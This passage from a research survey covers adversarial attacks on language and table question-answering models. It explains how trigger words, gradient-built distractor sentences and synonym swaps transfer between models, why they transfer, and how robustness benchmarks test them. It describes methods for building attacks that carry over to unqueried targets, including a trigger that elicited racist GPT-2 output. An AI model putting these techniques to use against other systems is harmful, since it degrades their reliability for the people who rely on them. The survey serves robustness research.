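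Transfer was much stronger in a different task, where a model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first. Wallace and colleagues chose single words using two models and tried them on a third, which used ELMo but otherwise had the same design as one of the two. The third model recognised 90.88% of the sentences that did follow, but only 0.50% with "nobody" in front of them. "Championship", which doesn't negate the sentence as "nobody" might, lowered the figure to 0.77%.

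### Sentences written with gradients

Wang, Pei and colleagues (2020), in *T3*, combined the two approaches. Their attack adds a sentence that resembles the question, as AddSent does, but uses the source model's gradients to choose the words:

1. Turn the question into a statement with a false answer. "Who ended the series in 1989?" becomes "Donald Trump ended the series in 1989."
2. Encode the statement as a set of numbers that follows its grammatical structure.
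3. Adjust the numbers until the source model gives the false answer, while changing them as little as possible.
4. Turn the numbers back into words. In this case the result was "Donald Trump ends a program on 1988."

The search also rejects sentences that share words with the one containing the real answer, to avoid contradicting it. These are the F1 scores for a version that can change the false answer as well:

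| Source of the added sentence | BERT | BiDAF |
|---|---|---|
| no added sentence | 88.6% | 70.6% |
| T3, built on the target itself | 33.2% | 17.6% |
| T3, built on a model of the same design | 36.4% | 22.5% |
| T3, built on the other design | 57.6% | 34.5% |
| AddSent | 52.6% | 32.0% |

The attack lost little strength when transferred between models of the same design. It lost a good deal more between BERT and BiDAF, where it did slightly less damage than AddSent, which needs no gradients. But AddSent normally has an advantage in this comparison because it can try up to five sentences on the target model, while the transferred attack tries only one.

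The paper also concludes that attacks transfer much more successfully from a better model to a weaker one, but its results show a real but modest difference. Sentences built on BERT lowered BiDAF's score by 36.1 points, to 34.5%, while sentences built on BiDAF lowered BERT's by 31.0 points, to 57.6%. The final scores are further apart mostly because BiDAF started 18 points lower. Two models are also too few to establish a rule.

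### Sixty-three text classifiers

Yuan and colleagues made the broadest measurements, testing every pair of 63 text classifiers in both directions. The classifiers sorted news stories by topic or film reviews by sentiment, and the attacks replaced words with synonyms. For each source model, the researchers took 500 altered texts that had fooled it and counted how many also fooled each target model. The table shows average rates for news stories under one attack. The CNNs in the table are networks that detect patterns in short runs of words. The BERT column covers three related models.

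| Source | Target: LSTM | Target: CNN | Target: BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.8% | 35.3% | 19.0% |
| CNN | 34.3% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| BERT | 35.7% | 34.8% | 39.6% |

Even within one type of network, fewer than half of the attacks carried over. Attacks built on LSTMs fooled the BERT models 19.0% of the time, while attacks built on the BERT models fooled LSTMs 35.7% of the time. Attacks built on BERT also fooled LSTMs slightly more often than attacks built on CNNs did, so these figures don't support Yuan and colleagues' claim that attacks built on BERT transfer slightly worse than others.

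To find out which differences between models matter most, the researchers varied one feature at a time and calculated how far the transfer rate fell below the base rate. These are the results for news stories:

| What differed between source and target | Synonym attack in the table above | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|
| Units of text (characters, pieces of words or whole words) | 28.6 points | 3.0 points |
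| Type of network | 19.7 points | 1.8 points |
| Word embeddings | 8.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Number of layers | 6.6 points | 1.3 points |

The genetic search works like the evolutionary search for table orders, but it searches over synonyms. The four features ranked in the same order under both attacks and in the tests on film reviews. But the differences nearly vanished with the genetic search, so a quite different kind of target model was almost as vulnerable as a copy of the source model. Results from one attack therefore don't show that changing a model's design protects it against others.

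Yuan and colleagues also used the averaged outputs of six varied models to work out general replacement rules, such as changing "excellent" to "splendid" in negative reviews. On news stories, the rules succeeded 69.0% of the time on average across the 63 models, without querying the target. The direct attack succeeded 69.1% of the time, using about 176 queries per text. When they repeated the process for the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the resulting rules succeeded against three new models 68.4% to 73.8% of the time.

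These rates are high for an attack that never queries its target, but the rules could replace up to 30% of the words in a text, and some replacements change its meaning. One rule for positive reviews changes "average" to "mediocre", which is more negative, so a classifier that then rates the review as less positive is arguably correct.

### Two image models with a shared part

In *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2017) slightly changed the pixels of an image, but not the question, to make a model give a particular wrong answer. They used two models that work quite differently. MCB processes every question with the same network, while N2NMN assembles a new network from modules for each question.

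For this test, the researchers picked 100 image-question pairs that both models answered correctly and chose a plausible wrong answer for each. Every attack succeeded on the model it was built on, so the transfer rate is the same whether it is calculated over all the pairs or only the successful attacks. Of the attacks built on MCB, 79 also worked on N2NMN, and 60 of those built on N2NMN also worked on MCB.

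These transfer rates are high for attacks that aim at one particular answer. Earlier research on image classifiers had found that almost no such attacks transferred. Xu and colleagues attribute the high rates to both models getting their description of the image from the same pretrained network, ResNet-152. An attack that corrupts this description would reach both models, even if they use it differently. The result is therefore weak evidence that attacks transfer between architectures, and it doesn't show whether trigger words in a question would.

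### Translation models that fail on different sentences

A translation model has to use context to tell apart the meanings of an ambiguous word. Emelin, Titov and Sennrich (2020), in *Detecting Word Sense Disambiguation Biases in Machine Translation for Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attacks*, added or replaced one adjective to push a model towards the wrong meaning. In a sentence about musicians who "worked out all the bugs" in their songs, a model correctly translated "bugs" into German as "Fehler" (errors). With "nasty" added before "bugs", it chose "Käfer" (beetles).

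They tried the same large pool of altered sentences on three types of network with the same training data, and compared the sets of successful attacks. The overlap between two sets is

overlap = attacks that fool both models / attacks that fool at least one

| Models compared | Film subtitles | News |
|---|---|---|
| Different types of network | 10.1% to 18.2% | 5.7% to 9.1% |
| Two copies of the same transformer | 25.2% | 12.4% |

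These numbers look very low beside those for the classifiers, but they measure something else. Suppose 100 attacks fool each model and 30 of them fool both. The transfer rate is 30%, but 170 attacks fool at least one model, so the overlap is only 17.6%. For two sets of equal size, an overlap J corresponds to a transfer rate of

t = 2J / (1 + J)

On this assumption, the highest overlap between different networks, 18.2%, corresponds to a transfer rate of about 31%, and the 25.2% overlap between the two copies corresponds to about 40%. Both transfer rates are close to those for news classifiers. The rates for news translation are lower, at 11% to 17% between different networks and 22% between copies.

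Most of the attacks that fooled one transformer failed on another with the same design, data and settings. Different random starting values were enough to change which sentences a model got wrong. Much of the variation between models therefore has nothing to do with the type of network, though Emelin and colleagues suggest that different types pick up different accidental patterns in the data.

### Language models and table orders

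Triggers optimised on one language model have transferred inconsistently to others. In an early successful case, Wallace and colleagues built a trigger that made a small version of GPT-2 produce explicitly racist text in 63 of 100 samples. The same trigger did so in 58 of 100 samples on a version about three times as large. The two models belong to the same family, so this was a fairly easy test of transfer.

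Evidence that attacks on tables carry over between models is missing. Dong and colleagues say in their introduction that the harmful row and column orders they find transfer across model families. But in their main experiments they search for a new order for each model, and they leave to future work the use of an open model as a stand-in for a closed one.

Random shuffles lowered the scores of every model tested, so the models share a weakness, but the orders that lower scores most may differ between models. One could test this by giving a Qwen model the worst orders for a Llama model and checking whether they lower its scores more than random orders do.

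## Why attacks carry over

If the same altered question fools two models, the models must have something in common. There are four main candidates, and each makes its own prediction about when an attack will transfer:

| What the models share | Why the attack transfers | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns in the training data | Both models learn the same accidental link between a word and an answer | It stops working on a model whose training data lacks the link |
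| Learned features | Both represent the input in a similar way, so the same change misleads both | Transfer increases as the models' representations become more alike |
| Input format | The change reaches both models in the same form | It fails on a model whose input leaves out whatever the attacker changed |
| Ancestry | One model started from the other's parameters or learned from its outputs | Related models share triggers that unrelated models lack |

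These explanations overlap. Training data shapes a model's features, and a model that learns from another's outputs is using them as training data.

### One word, three models

Suppose a table model learns from 1,000 questions, 100 of which contain the word "not". The right operator is "next" for 60 of those 100 questions, but for only 90 of the other 900. The odds of "next" are 60 to 40 with "not" and 90 to 810 without it, so they are 13.5 times as high when the word is present.

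A simple model that adds up a weight for each word would give "not" a weight of log 13.5, or about 2.6, if no other word mattered. A second model reads the question word by word and learns an effect of 2.1 for "not" from the same data. A third model has the same design as the first, but in its training data "next" is right for 10% of questions both with and without "not". The odds are equal, so the weight is log 1 = 0.

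The table shows how strongly each model favours the other operators over "next" with "not" added to two questions. A negative number means the model switches to "next".

| Model | Question 1 (1.8 before the attack) | Question 2 (2.3 before the attack) |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up word weights | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Reads word by word | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| Adds up word weights, balanced data | 1.8 | 2.3 |

The attack on question 1 transfers to a model with a different architecture, but not to one with the same architecture trained on balanced data. The attack on question 2 does not transfer because the second model learned the link slightly less strongly than the first.

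### Words that go with a label

Wallace and colleagues looked for links like this in the task where a model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. They used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would by chance:

PMI(word, label) = log [p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label))]

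In the invented data, 6% of the questions contain "not" and need "next". The share expected by chance is 10% × 15% = 1.5%, so the PMI is log(6/1.5) = log 4, or about 1.4. In the balanced data, the PMI is 0.

Wallace and colleagues ranked all the words in the second sentences by PMI and checked where the triggers from their gradient search ranked. All ten triggers for "contradicts" were above the 97th percentile, with "nobody" at the top. Eight of the ten for "neither" were also above the 97th, but only five of the ten for "follows" were above the 95th. The triggers for "follows" also mostly failed as attacks. Wallace and colleagues suspect that models choose this label when the two sentences share many words, and no fixed trigger can increase the overlap for every pair.

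They also tried the reverse, putting the words with the highest PMI for "contradicts" in front of sentences that do follow. "No" reduced one model's accuracy on these from 89.46% to 2.26%, though "no" can turn a true sentence into a false one. "Tv", which can't do that, reduced accuracy to 1.45%. This is good evidence for the first explanation, because they found the word without searching the model.

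Yuan and colleagues ran a similar test on their 63 text classifiers. They chose synonyms by PMI alone, favouring those that went less with the correct label and more with the others. The table compares these replacements with the rules they had derived from six models:

| Target | News, PMI only | News, six models | Film reviews, PMI only | Film reviews, six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 63 models (average) | 39.6% | 69.0% | 79.0% | 87.7% |
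| An LSTM | 45.1% | 75.9% | 87.3% | 95.3% |
| BERT | 19.7% | 33.0% | 45.1% | 58.3% |

Counting words in the training data was enough to achieve more than half of the attack's success on news and most of it on film reviews. Some replacements probably changed the meaning of the text, but others relied on arbitrary patterns in the data. In the film reviews, "flaws" appears mainly in positive reviews and "flaw" in negative ones, so replacing "flaws" with "flaw" makes a positive review look negative to the model.

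BERT was much harder to fool. This would fit the data explanation, since BERT had already learned from a large amount of other text, where these links may not hold. But BERT also splits words into pieces, and this difference in input format could also explain the result.

### Text that looks like an answer

For questions about passages, the match with word statistics is weaker. Wallace and colleagues calculated which words tend to occur within four words of the answer for each type of question. "Because" ranked highest for "why" questions and appears in their trigger. Of the 30 words and punctuation marks around the target answers in one set of triggers, 18 ranked above the 90th percentile. But five, including "how" in the trigger for "who" questions, never appeared near an answer of the right type.

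Triggers made from high-PMI words also had little effect on BiDAF, the source model. For "when" questions, the best one succeeded 29.1% of the time, compared with 28.6% for the date alone and 44.0% for the trigger from the gradient search. The gain was larger for "who" questions, where the success rate rose from 13.8% to 25.5%, but that was still far below the gradient-search trigger's 48.3%.

The type of question seems to matter more. When questions were cut down to just the question word, the triggers succeeded 96% to 100% of the time, because BiDAF picked whatever best fitted the question type. Other reading models may well share this weakness. Wallace and colleagues cite earlier work finding that such models often give the same answer when only the question word is left.

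However, they ran the test only on BiDAF, so it doesn't explain why some triggers also fooled QANet, which has a different design. All their reading models had also learned from the same dataset, SQuAD. Their transfer results therefore fit the data explanation, but would look the same if the models shared features for some other reason.

### Useful but fragile patterns

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that models are vulnerable because they learn patterns that predict the right answer but are easy to disturb. Different models learn the same patterns from similar data, so an attack that disturbs one of these patterns can work on every model that relies on it.

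They call any number calculated from the input a feature. If the correct label y is +1 or −1, a feature f is useful when it tends to agree with the label:

average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ above 0

It is robust if it remains useful after the worst change δ that an attacker is allowed to make:

average of the minimum over δ of y · f(x + δ) ≥ γ, for some γ above 0

A feature can be useful for prediction without being robust to attack. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so models learn these fragile features along with the robust ones.

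To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks wrong to people:

1. Take a photograph, for example of a dog.
2. Change its pixels very slightly, until an ordinary classifier sees a cat.
3. Label the photograph "cat" and add it to the training set.
4. Train a new classifier on these photographs and test it on normal ones with correct labels.

In one version, the wrong label was random. In the other, each class always got the same wrong label, so anything visible in the picture pointed to the wrong answer.

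| Training set | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Part of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Same wrong label for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

A classifier that learned only patterns that people can see would do very badly after the third kind of training. The classifiers trained this way did far better than chance, so the tiny changes must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats.

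Ilyas and colleagues then trained five network designs on the third kind of data, which they had made with a ResNet-50 network. The designs that learned the most from this data were also, when trained normally, the ones most often fooled by attacks made for ResNet-50. We would expect this if attacks transfer through shared fragile features, but five designs is a small sample, and some may simply be better at learning any subtle pattern.

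Not all attacks work this way. Ilyas and colleagues cite an experiment by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed image changes that fool one model but don't transfer to others. Training on those changes doesn't produce a good classifier, so they seem to exploit faults specific to that model.

Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* that most research on transfer concerns image classification. In text, an attacker can't change a word very slightly, but the definitions allow any set of changes, including adding a phrase that doesn't change the question's meaning.

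In the invented data, let y be +1 when "next" is the right operator and −1 otherwise, and let f record whether the question contains "not". Ilyas and colleagues require features to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so f is 3 with the word and −1/3 without it. The average of y · f is then 0.3, so the feature is useful. If an attacker can add "not" to every question that doesn't need "next", the average falls to −2.4 and the word now points to the wrong answer.

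The shared-features explanation is easier to test on text than on images, for two reasons. People can see the word "not" and judge whether it should affect the answer, but they can't do that with an invisible pattern of pixels. And a single inserted word switches a feature fully on, whereas an image attack has to combine many small changes. But nobody has repeated the experiment with wrong labels on a question-answering model.

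### How a network arrangement affects transfer

The data doesn't completely determine how a network represents what it learns. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) kept a small network's design fixed and varied only the patterns in its data.

A network often has to represent more features than it has dimensions (the separate numbers in its internal representation). It then represents features as overlapping directions, which is called superposition. For example, a network with seven classes and two dimensions can only spread seven directions around a circle, so evidence for one class also counts slightly for or against others. An attacker can add up these side effects by making small changes to many inputs.

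Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starts on three kinds of data and tried attacks from one network on another:

| Patterns in the data | Average transfer rate |
|---|---|
| Evidence for each class occurs independently | 5% |
| Classes occur in pairs | 33% |
| Classes occur in a fixed circular pattern | 98% |

With independent data, each network arranged the classes differently, so a side effect that helped the attacker in one network could hinder the attacker in another. The circular pattern made all the networks arrange the classes in nearly the same way. This experiment connects the first two explanations, because the data affects transfer by shaping the features. It also shows that attacks may barely transfer between networks with the same data and design if the data doesn't determine the arrangement.

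Unlike Ilyas and colleagues, Stevinson and colleagues hold that a feature's fragility depends on what it overlaps with, so the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another. In support, they found no successful attacks in 1,000 attempts when the network had as many dimensions as classes. But those were toy networks with no misleading patterns in their data. More dimensions wouldn't help the table model with "not", because the link to "next" is in its training data.

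The image classifiers in the same study also arranged their classes similarly across random starts, but the transfer rates above come only from the toy networks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports that features overlap about twice as much in ordinary models as in models trained on attacked inputs (adversarial training).

*Defense That Attacks* (2025), which varied the training method and design of image classifiers separately, found that attacks built on these more robust models transfer better than attacks built on less robust ones, even to other designs. This is probably because a robust model has fewer peculiarities to exploit, so an attack on it has to disturb features that other models also use.

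### What reaches the model

An attack can only transfer if the change reaches the target model. TableFormer receives no information about row order, so shuffling a table's rows hardly ever changed its answers. A row-order attack would not work on it, however similar its training data was to that of the model first attacked.

Less extreme differences in format also matter. In Yuan and colleagues' tests on news stories, attacks built on one group of word-based models fooled others in the group 45.7% of the time, but fooled models that process individual characters only 21.4% of the time. Attacks built on the character-based models fooled other character-based models 38.6% of the time and the word-based models 26.1% of the time. "Flaws" and "flaw" are separate entries in a word-based model's vocabulary, but they are nearly the same input to a character-based model. The effect of format almost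 disappeared with a different attack, so it can't be the whole explanation.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, show mathematically why it matters where the attacker makes the change. Suppose a model turns an input x into a representation φ(x) and calculates its output as

f(x) = w · φ(x)

If a second model's representation is a rotated copy of the first's, and its weights compensate for the rotation, the two models give the same output for every input. Any change to the input therefore affects both equally. But if an attacker adds the same vector δ directly to each model's representation, the output changes by w · δ in the first model and by w · (Qδ) in the second, where w is the first model's weights and Q rotates the second model's representation back to the first's. In two dimensions with w = (1, 0), adding δ = (1, 0) raises the first output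 by 1, but if Q is a quarter turn, the second output doesn't change. In 4,096 dimensions, with δ still parallel to w and Q a random rotation, the second effect is on average only about 1% as large as the first.

Experiments support this. Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random initialization. Changes to the images transferred well between classifiers, while changes to the internal representations mostly did not.

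Trigger words are changes to the input, and all language models accept text, including tables written out as text. This shared format makes transfer possible, but it doesn't explain why "not" would push two models towards the same wrong operator.

Changing a table's layout would directly test the effect of format. If column order matters more than row order because the text lists the table row by row, writing the same table column by column should make row order matter more.

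### Models that learn from other models

Today's language models are often related. Developers start from an existing model's parameters, or train a new model on an older one's outputs.

Gupta and colleagues tested the first kind of relationship with 13 versions of one small Llama model, made by training it further on three datasets. Attacks on the internal representations consistently transferred between these versions, although they had failed to transfer between independently developed language models. The cosine similarity of the versions' representations was above 0.9, where 1 means that two representations point the same way. For the independent models, it was below 0.05.

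Similarly, two image question-answering models shared a pretrained network but had different designs, and most attacks on one also worked on the other.

For the second kind of relationship, the best evidence comes from words that switch reasoning on. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Think*, studied models that can answer with or without writing out their reasoning. Models such as DeepSeek's and Qwen3 usually begin their reasoning with "Okay" or a similar word, and developers use these texts to train other models. Yang and colleagues started the reply with an empty reasoning section, which normally switches reasoning off, then added a new tag and a single word. These are the accuracies on 500 maths problems:

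| Model | Its training examples begin with | Reasoning off | With "We" | With "Okay" | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Okay | 83.2% | 82.2% | 92.3% | 94.6% |
| DASD-4B-Thinking | We need | 82.4% | 88.8% | not reported | 90.8% |

"Okay" restored most of the benefit of reasoning for Qwen3-8B, while "We" had no effect. "We" did work for a model whose training examples begin with "We need". The method with "Okay" also raised accuracy by 4.8 to 13.8 percentage points in four other models from the Phi, Llama and Qwen families, all of which had learned from examples that begin with "Okay".

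These words fit the definition of a trigger word, but they aren't attacks because they improve the answers. Yang and colleagues conclude that the effect comes from the training data, not the architecture. Their results suggest this, but the training data for the two models in the table differs by more than one word. A cleaner test would be to train the same model twice on the same examples, changing only the opening word.

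If they are right, this kind of ancestry is another form of the data explanation. The older model's behaviors become patterns in the newer model's training data, and a harmful trigger could spread the same way.

Shared ancestry doesn't explain every case. Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023), in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, found that a trigger that makes GPT-2 produce racist text also works on OPT-350M, a model from another company. They suggest that a trigger acts like a summary of the text it is meant to produce, and GPT-2's representation of this trigger was close to its representations of racist text. But a trigger for arguments against vaccination was close to arguments on both sides, and the model sometimes wrote in favour of vaccines. They analysed only GPT-2's representations, so it is a guess that the same closeness exists in OPT.

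In CatAttack, attacks on DeepSeek V3 transferred less well to R1, which is from the same family, than to a smaller Qwen model trained on R1's outputs. This seems to contradict the ancestry explanation, but the smaller model also makes more mistakes without any attack, which could easily hide an effect of ancestry.

### Why transfer fails, and how to find the cause

The same explanations account for many failures to transfer. A long search against one model, with or without gradients, can exploit the exact arrangement of its features, which another model is unlikely to share. This would explain why Jia and Liang's gibberish strings transferred poorly, while their misleading sentences, which exploit a simple resemblance to the question, transferred well. Two of Emelin and colleagues' translation models had the same design and learned from the same sentences, yet most attacks on one failed on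 the other. Their random starts must have led to different features, or to different strengths for the same feature, as in question 2 of the invented example.

To separate the causes, researchers would have to vary them one at a time. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) does this for a different problem, cognitive biases in language models. It takes models that differ in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, and swaps the datasets used in the later stage. If a bias moves with the dataset, the dataset is the likely source, but if it stays with the model after the swap, the source is pretraining.

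A similar experiment for trigger words could start with a table model that has learned a link between "not" and "next". Researchers would find phrases that fool it, then try them on five kinds of target, each trained from several random starts:

1. The same design and data. This gives the base rate.
2. A different design with the same data. If the phrases still work, the design matters little.
3. The same design with balanced data. If the phrases fail here, the link in the data was necessary.
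4. The same design and data, but with a different input format, such as characters instead of words.
5. The source model itself, trained further on balanced data. If the phrases still work here but not on the third kind of target, the model has kept the weakness in its inherited parameters.

Training a new model on the source's answers would be a poor test of ancestry, because the source would choose "next" for many questions containing "not", which would put the link back into the new model's data.

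Researchers can't set shared features directly, so these need a separate comparison. Among targets with the same data, the phrases should work best on those whose representations are most similar to the source's. The similarity measure should ignore rotations, since these make no difference to an attack on the input. Cosine similarity changes when one model's representations are rotated, so it could rate two models as unrelated even though the same phrases fool both.

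Nobody appears to have run this experiment on question-answering models. Neural Programmer would be a good model to start with because it is small enough to train many times and its programs show which operator each phrase has changed.

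## How the robustness of learned reasoning is tested

There are two basic ways to test whether a model answers a question for the right reasons. One is to change the input without changing the right answer, and check that the model's answer stays the same. This catches oversensitivity. The other is to change the input so that the right answer changes, and check that the model gives the new one. This catches overstability.

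### One question, two tests

Suppose a table lists four nations by gold medals: Norway with 9, Japan with 6, Canada with 4 and Italy with 1. Two hypothetical models correctly answer "Norway" when asked which nation won the most. Model A takes the top row. Model B compares the medal counts, but if the question contains the word "not", it then moves down one row.

| Test | Right answer | Model A | Model B |
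|---|---|---|---|
| Original question and table | Norway | Norway | Norway |
| "In not a lot of words" added to the question | Norway | Norway | Japan |
| Japan's gold medals changed from 6 to 12 | Japan | Norway | Japan |

Model A passes the first test and fails the second, and model B does the opposite. Model A ignores the question, so adding a harmless phrase to the question can't change its answer. But it would fail if the rows were shuffled, which also leaves the right answer the same. Passing with one kind of harmless change is therefore weak evidence that a model would pass with others.

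The word-deletion test is a rough version of the second test, since most questions lose their meaning when only a few words are left.

### Contrast sets

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed a standard way to run the second test. People who know a dataset well edit some of its test questions slightly, usually in ways that change the right answer. The edited versions of a question form its contrast set. A model's consistency is the share of sets in which it gets every version right, including the original.

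Gardner and colleagues describe this as almost the opposite of an adversarial example, in which the model's answer changes but the correct answer doesn't. They also advise against looking at a model's answers while writing the changes, because the result would then reflect that model's quirks.

Gardner et al. (2020) built contrast sets for ten datasets, including DROP, whose questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic over a passage. When a DROP question asks which of two events came first, the passage usually describes them in order, so a model can do well by picking the one it reads first. They removed this shortcut by reordering the events or changing their dates. They also replaced words like "shortest" with "longest" and added reasoning steps to some questions.

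MTMSN, a model based on BERT, dropped from an F1 of 79.9% to 54.2% and got every version right in only 39.0% of the sets. It scored 67.5% on questions with added steps but 47.3% on those where the order of events had changed, so removing the shortcut lowered its score more than adding steps did.

Another dataset consists of film reviews, which the researchers rewrote to express the opposite opinion. BERT classified 93.8% of the original reviews and 84.2% of the rewritten ones correctly, but got both versions right for only 77.8% of pairs. This is about as low as the first two figures allow, so BERT almost never got both wrong. Getting exactly one right means giving both versions the same label, so nearly all of these failures were cases of overstability.

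To check whether the changed questions were simply harder, the researchers answered some of them, with nobody answering questions they had written themselves. On four datasets, the researchers' scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, while the models' scores fell by 4.6 to 15.2. Harder questions therefore don't explain most of the models' losses on these datasets, which did not include DROP.

### RobuT: ten harmless changes

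Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) ran the first large-scale test in *RobuT*. They made about 140,000 pairs of original and altered examples from three datasets, including WikiTableQuestions. Fifteen graduate students made the changes that required judgement, such as renaming a "runner-up" column "second place", splitting a "score" column into one for each team, or removing a column that readers could work out from another.

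The students also reworded questions while watching how TaBERT, a small table model, responded, and looked for wordings that changed its answers. These paraphrases are therefore attacks built against TaBERT, and the results for other models measure how well the attacks transfer.

The table shows the share of each model's correct answers on WikiTableQuestions that stayed correct after the change. TAPEX and OmniTab take each input table as text and generate an answer.

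| | TAPAS | TableFormer | TAPEX | OmniTab | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column names replaced with synonyms | 81.1% | 83.2% | 84.6% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Rows shuffled | 74.8% | 97.0% | 71.7% | 77.8% | 90.2% |
| Columns shuffled | 86.5% | 99.1% | 81.4% | 89.2% | 93.3% |
| Columns split | 73.4% | 74.8% | 71.4% | 74.7% | 81.4% |
| Key words in the question replaced | 77.8% | 78.5% | 84.3% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
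| Two or three kinds of change together | 64.7% | 63.4% | 70.5% | 74.0% | 83.2% |

TableFormer's design protects it almost completely against shuffling, but it did no better than the others when a column was renamed. GPT-3 was the most robust against most of the changes, but its initial accuracy was only 42.9%, compared with 61.0% for OmniTab, and OmniTab still answered more questions correctly after every change.

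GPT-3 may have been even more robust than these figures suggest. Zhao and colleagues ran it at a temperature of 0.7, so it would have changed some of its answers even if the question had stayed the same. They also tested it on only 200 examples of each change.

### FREB-TQA: both tests on the same questions

RobuT never changes the values in a table in a way that affects the answer, so model A could do quite well on much of it. *FREB-TQA* (Zhou, Mesgar and colleagues, 2024) includes both tests. The full benchmark has 75,205 altered examples based on 8,590 questions. For about 2,000 questions that require counting, comparing or arithmetic, three annotators cut the table down to the relevant part and then edited one or two values in two ways, one that changed the right answer and one that didn't.

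In one example, the question is who received the fewest votes. The answer is Olsson with 4, and Leslie has the next fewest with 15. Raising Leslie's votes to 1,500 doesn't change the right answer, but raising Olsson's to 361 makes it Leslie.

The table shows how often an edit changed the answer to a WikiTableQuestions question from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Lower rates are better. Binder uses GPT-3.5 to write a program, then runs it on the question's table.

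| Model | Accuracy before the edits | Right answer stays the same | Right answer changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAPEX | 48.0% | 5.7% | 30.0% |
| OmniTab | 54.7% | 4.8% | 26.5% |
| TAPAS | 48.6% | 3.8% | 16.4% |
| Binder | 50.9% | 8.0% | 14.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 51.7% | 8.8% | 23.2% |
| Llama 2 | 33.9% | 6.3% | 32.5% |

Every model did much worse when the right answer changed. TAPEX was more stable than Binder in the first test but failed about twice as often in the second, so someone who ran only the first would have picked the wrong model. Llama 2's figure is especially poor, almost as high as the 33.9% a model would lose if it always repeated its old answers and so got every previously correct one wrong. But Llama 2's figure also includes wrong answers that became right, so we can't tell how often it ignored an edit.

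Zhou and colleagues also deleted the cells needed to answer the question. GPT-3.5 still answered 16.5% of the questions from WikiTableQuestions correctly, compared with 42.1% with full tables and 7.0% with no table. On tables from financial reports, TAPEX and OmniTab still got a few answers right, all of them "2019". The models had apparently learned that 2019 was often the answer.

### Tables that contain errors

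The newest models tested in either benchmark were GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Some later studies have shuffled tables for newer models, as in the permutation attacks described earlier, while others have used tables that contain errors. If a table of taxi rides lists a fare of −1, a good system should detect the error before it calculates the average fare per mile. A system that includes the invalid fare will get the wrong answer.

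Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RADAR*, inserted five kinds of errors into tables and calculated the right answer from a repaired copy. Each table has only one kind of error, in at most a tenth of its rows, but an ordinary calculation always goes wrong. The researchers told every model to watch for all five kinds. These are the accuracies of three models that could write and run code:

| | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 |
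|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 100% | 84.9% | 98.1% |
| Extreme values | 83.3% | 64.6% | 60.4% |
| Inconsistent formats, such as "22 lbs" and "22 pounds" | 79.2% | 73.6% | 73.6% |
| Obviously wrong entries, such as "9999" or "TEST" | 54.7% | 54.7% | 41.5% |
| Missing values | 50.9% | 73.6% | 37.7% |
| Contradictions, such as a ride that ends before it starts | 41.1% | 44.6% | 30.4% |

Contradictions were the hardest for all three, probably because each cell looks normal on its own.

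In May 2026, Dutta, Nigam and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions*, tested newer models on 506 damaged tables from WikiTableQuestions. The damage resembles what happens when software extracts tables from scanned pages. For example, a 5 becomes an S, two rows merge into one, or a column slips down out of line with the others. A careful reader can mentally repair the table, so the right answer stays the same. These are the results when the models received the table as text and could run code:

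| | Original tables | Damaged tables | Damaged tables, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84.0% | 65.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 78.9% | 84.5% |

The abstract's figure of 68% for these two models on damaged tables matches the average over ten setups. In some of these, the models received an image of the table or could not run code.

The warning helped with misread characters but much less with columns that had slipped down. GPT-5.4 answered 36.1% of the slipped-column questions correctly with or without the warning, and Opus 4.6 improved only from 52.5% to 57.4%. Opus 4.6 answered every question correctly when rows had shifted sideways. In a table written as text, a sideways shift is visible within a single line, while a column that has slipped down leaves most lines looking normal.

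Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, asked whether models fail because they miss the errors or because they don't know what to do about them. They used 154 faulty tables from RADAR, on which people had marked every error that affects the answer and worked out how to deal with it. The models answered each question with the original table, with the errors marked, and with the errors repaired. With code, their accuracies were:

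| | Errors not marked | Errors marked | Errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 46.8% | 56.5% | 98.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 25.3% | 33.8% | 92.9% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 47.4% | 58.4% | 97.4% |

Marking the errors helped so little that the gains could be due to chance. Most of the difficulty was in deciding whether to correct a value or leave out the row, and then doing it properly.

The models also had trouble finding the errors, and their success depended on where the errors were. When Zhang and colleagues moved the faulty rows from the top of the table to the bottom, GPT-5 Mini without code went from finding all the errors in 43.9% of cases to 60.6%. The other two models improved by nearly 12 points. Row order doesn't change the right answer, so this is also oversensitivity, though in the search for errors instead of the final answer.

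### Checking the altered questions

People need to check that the altered questions really have the recorded answers, preferably people who didn't write them.

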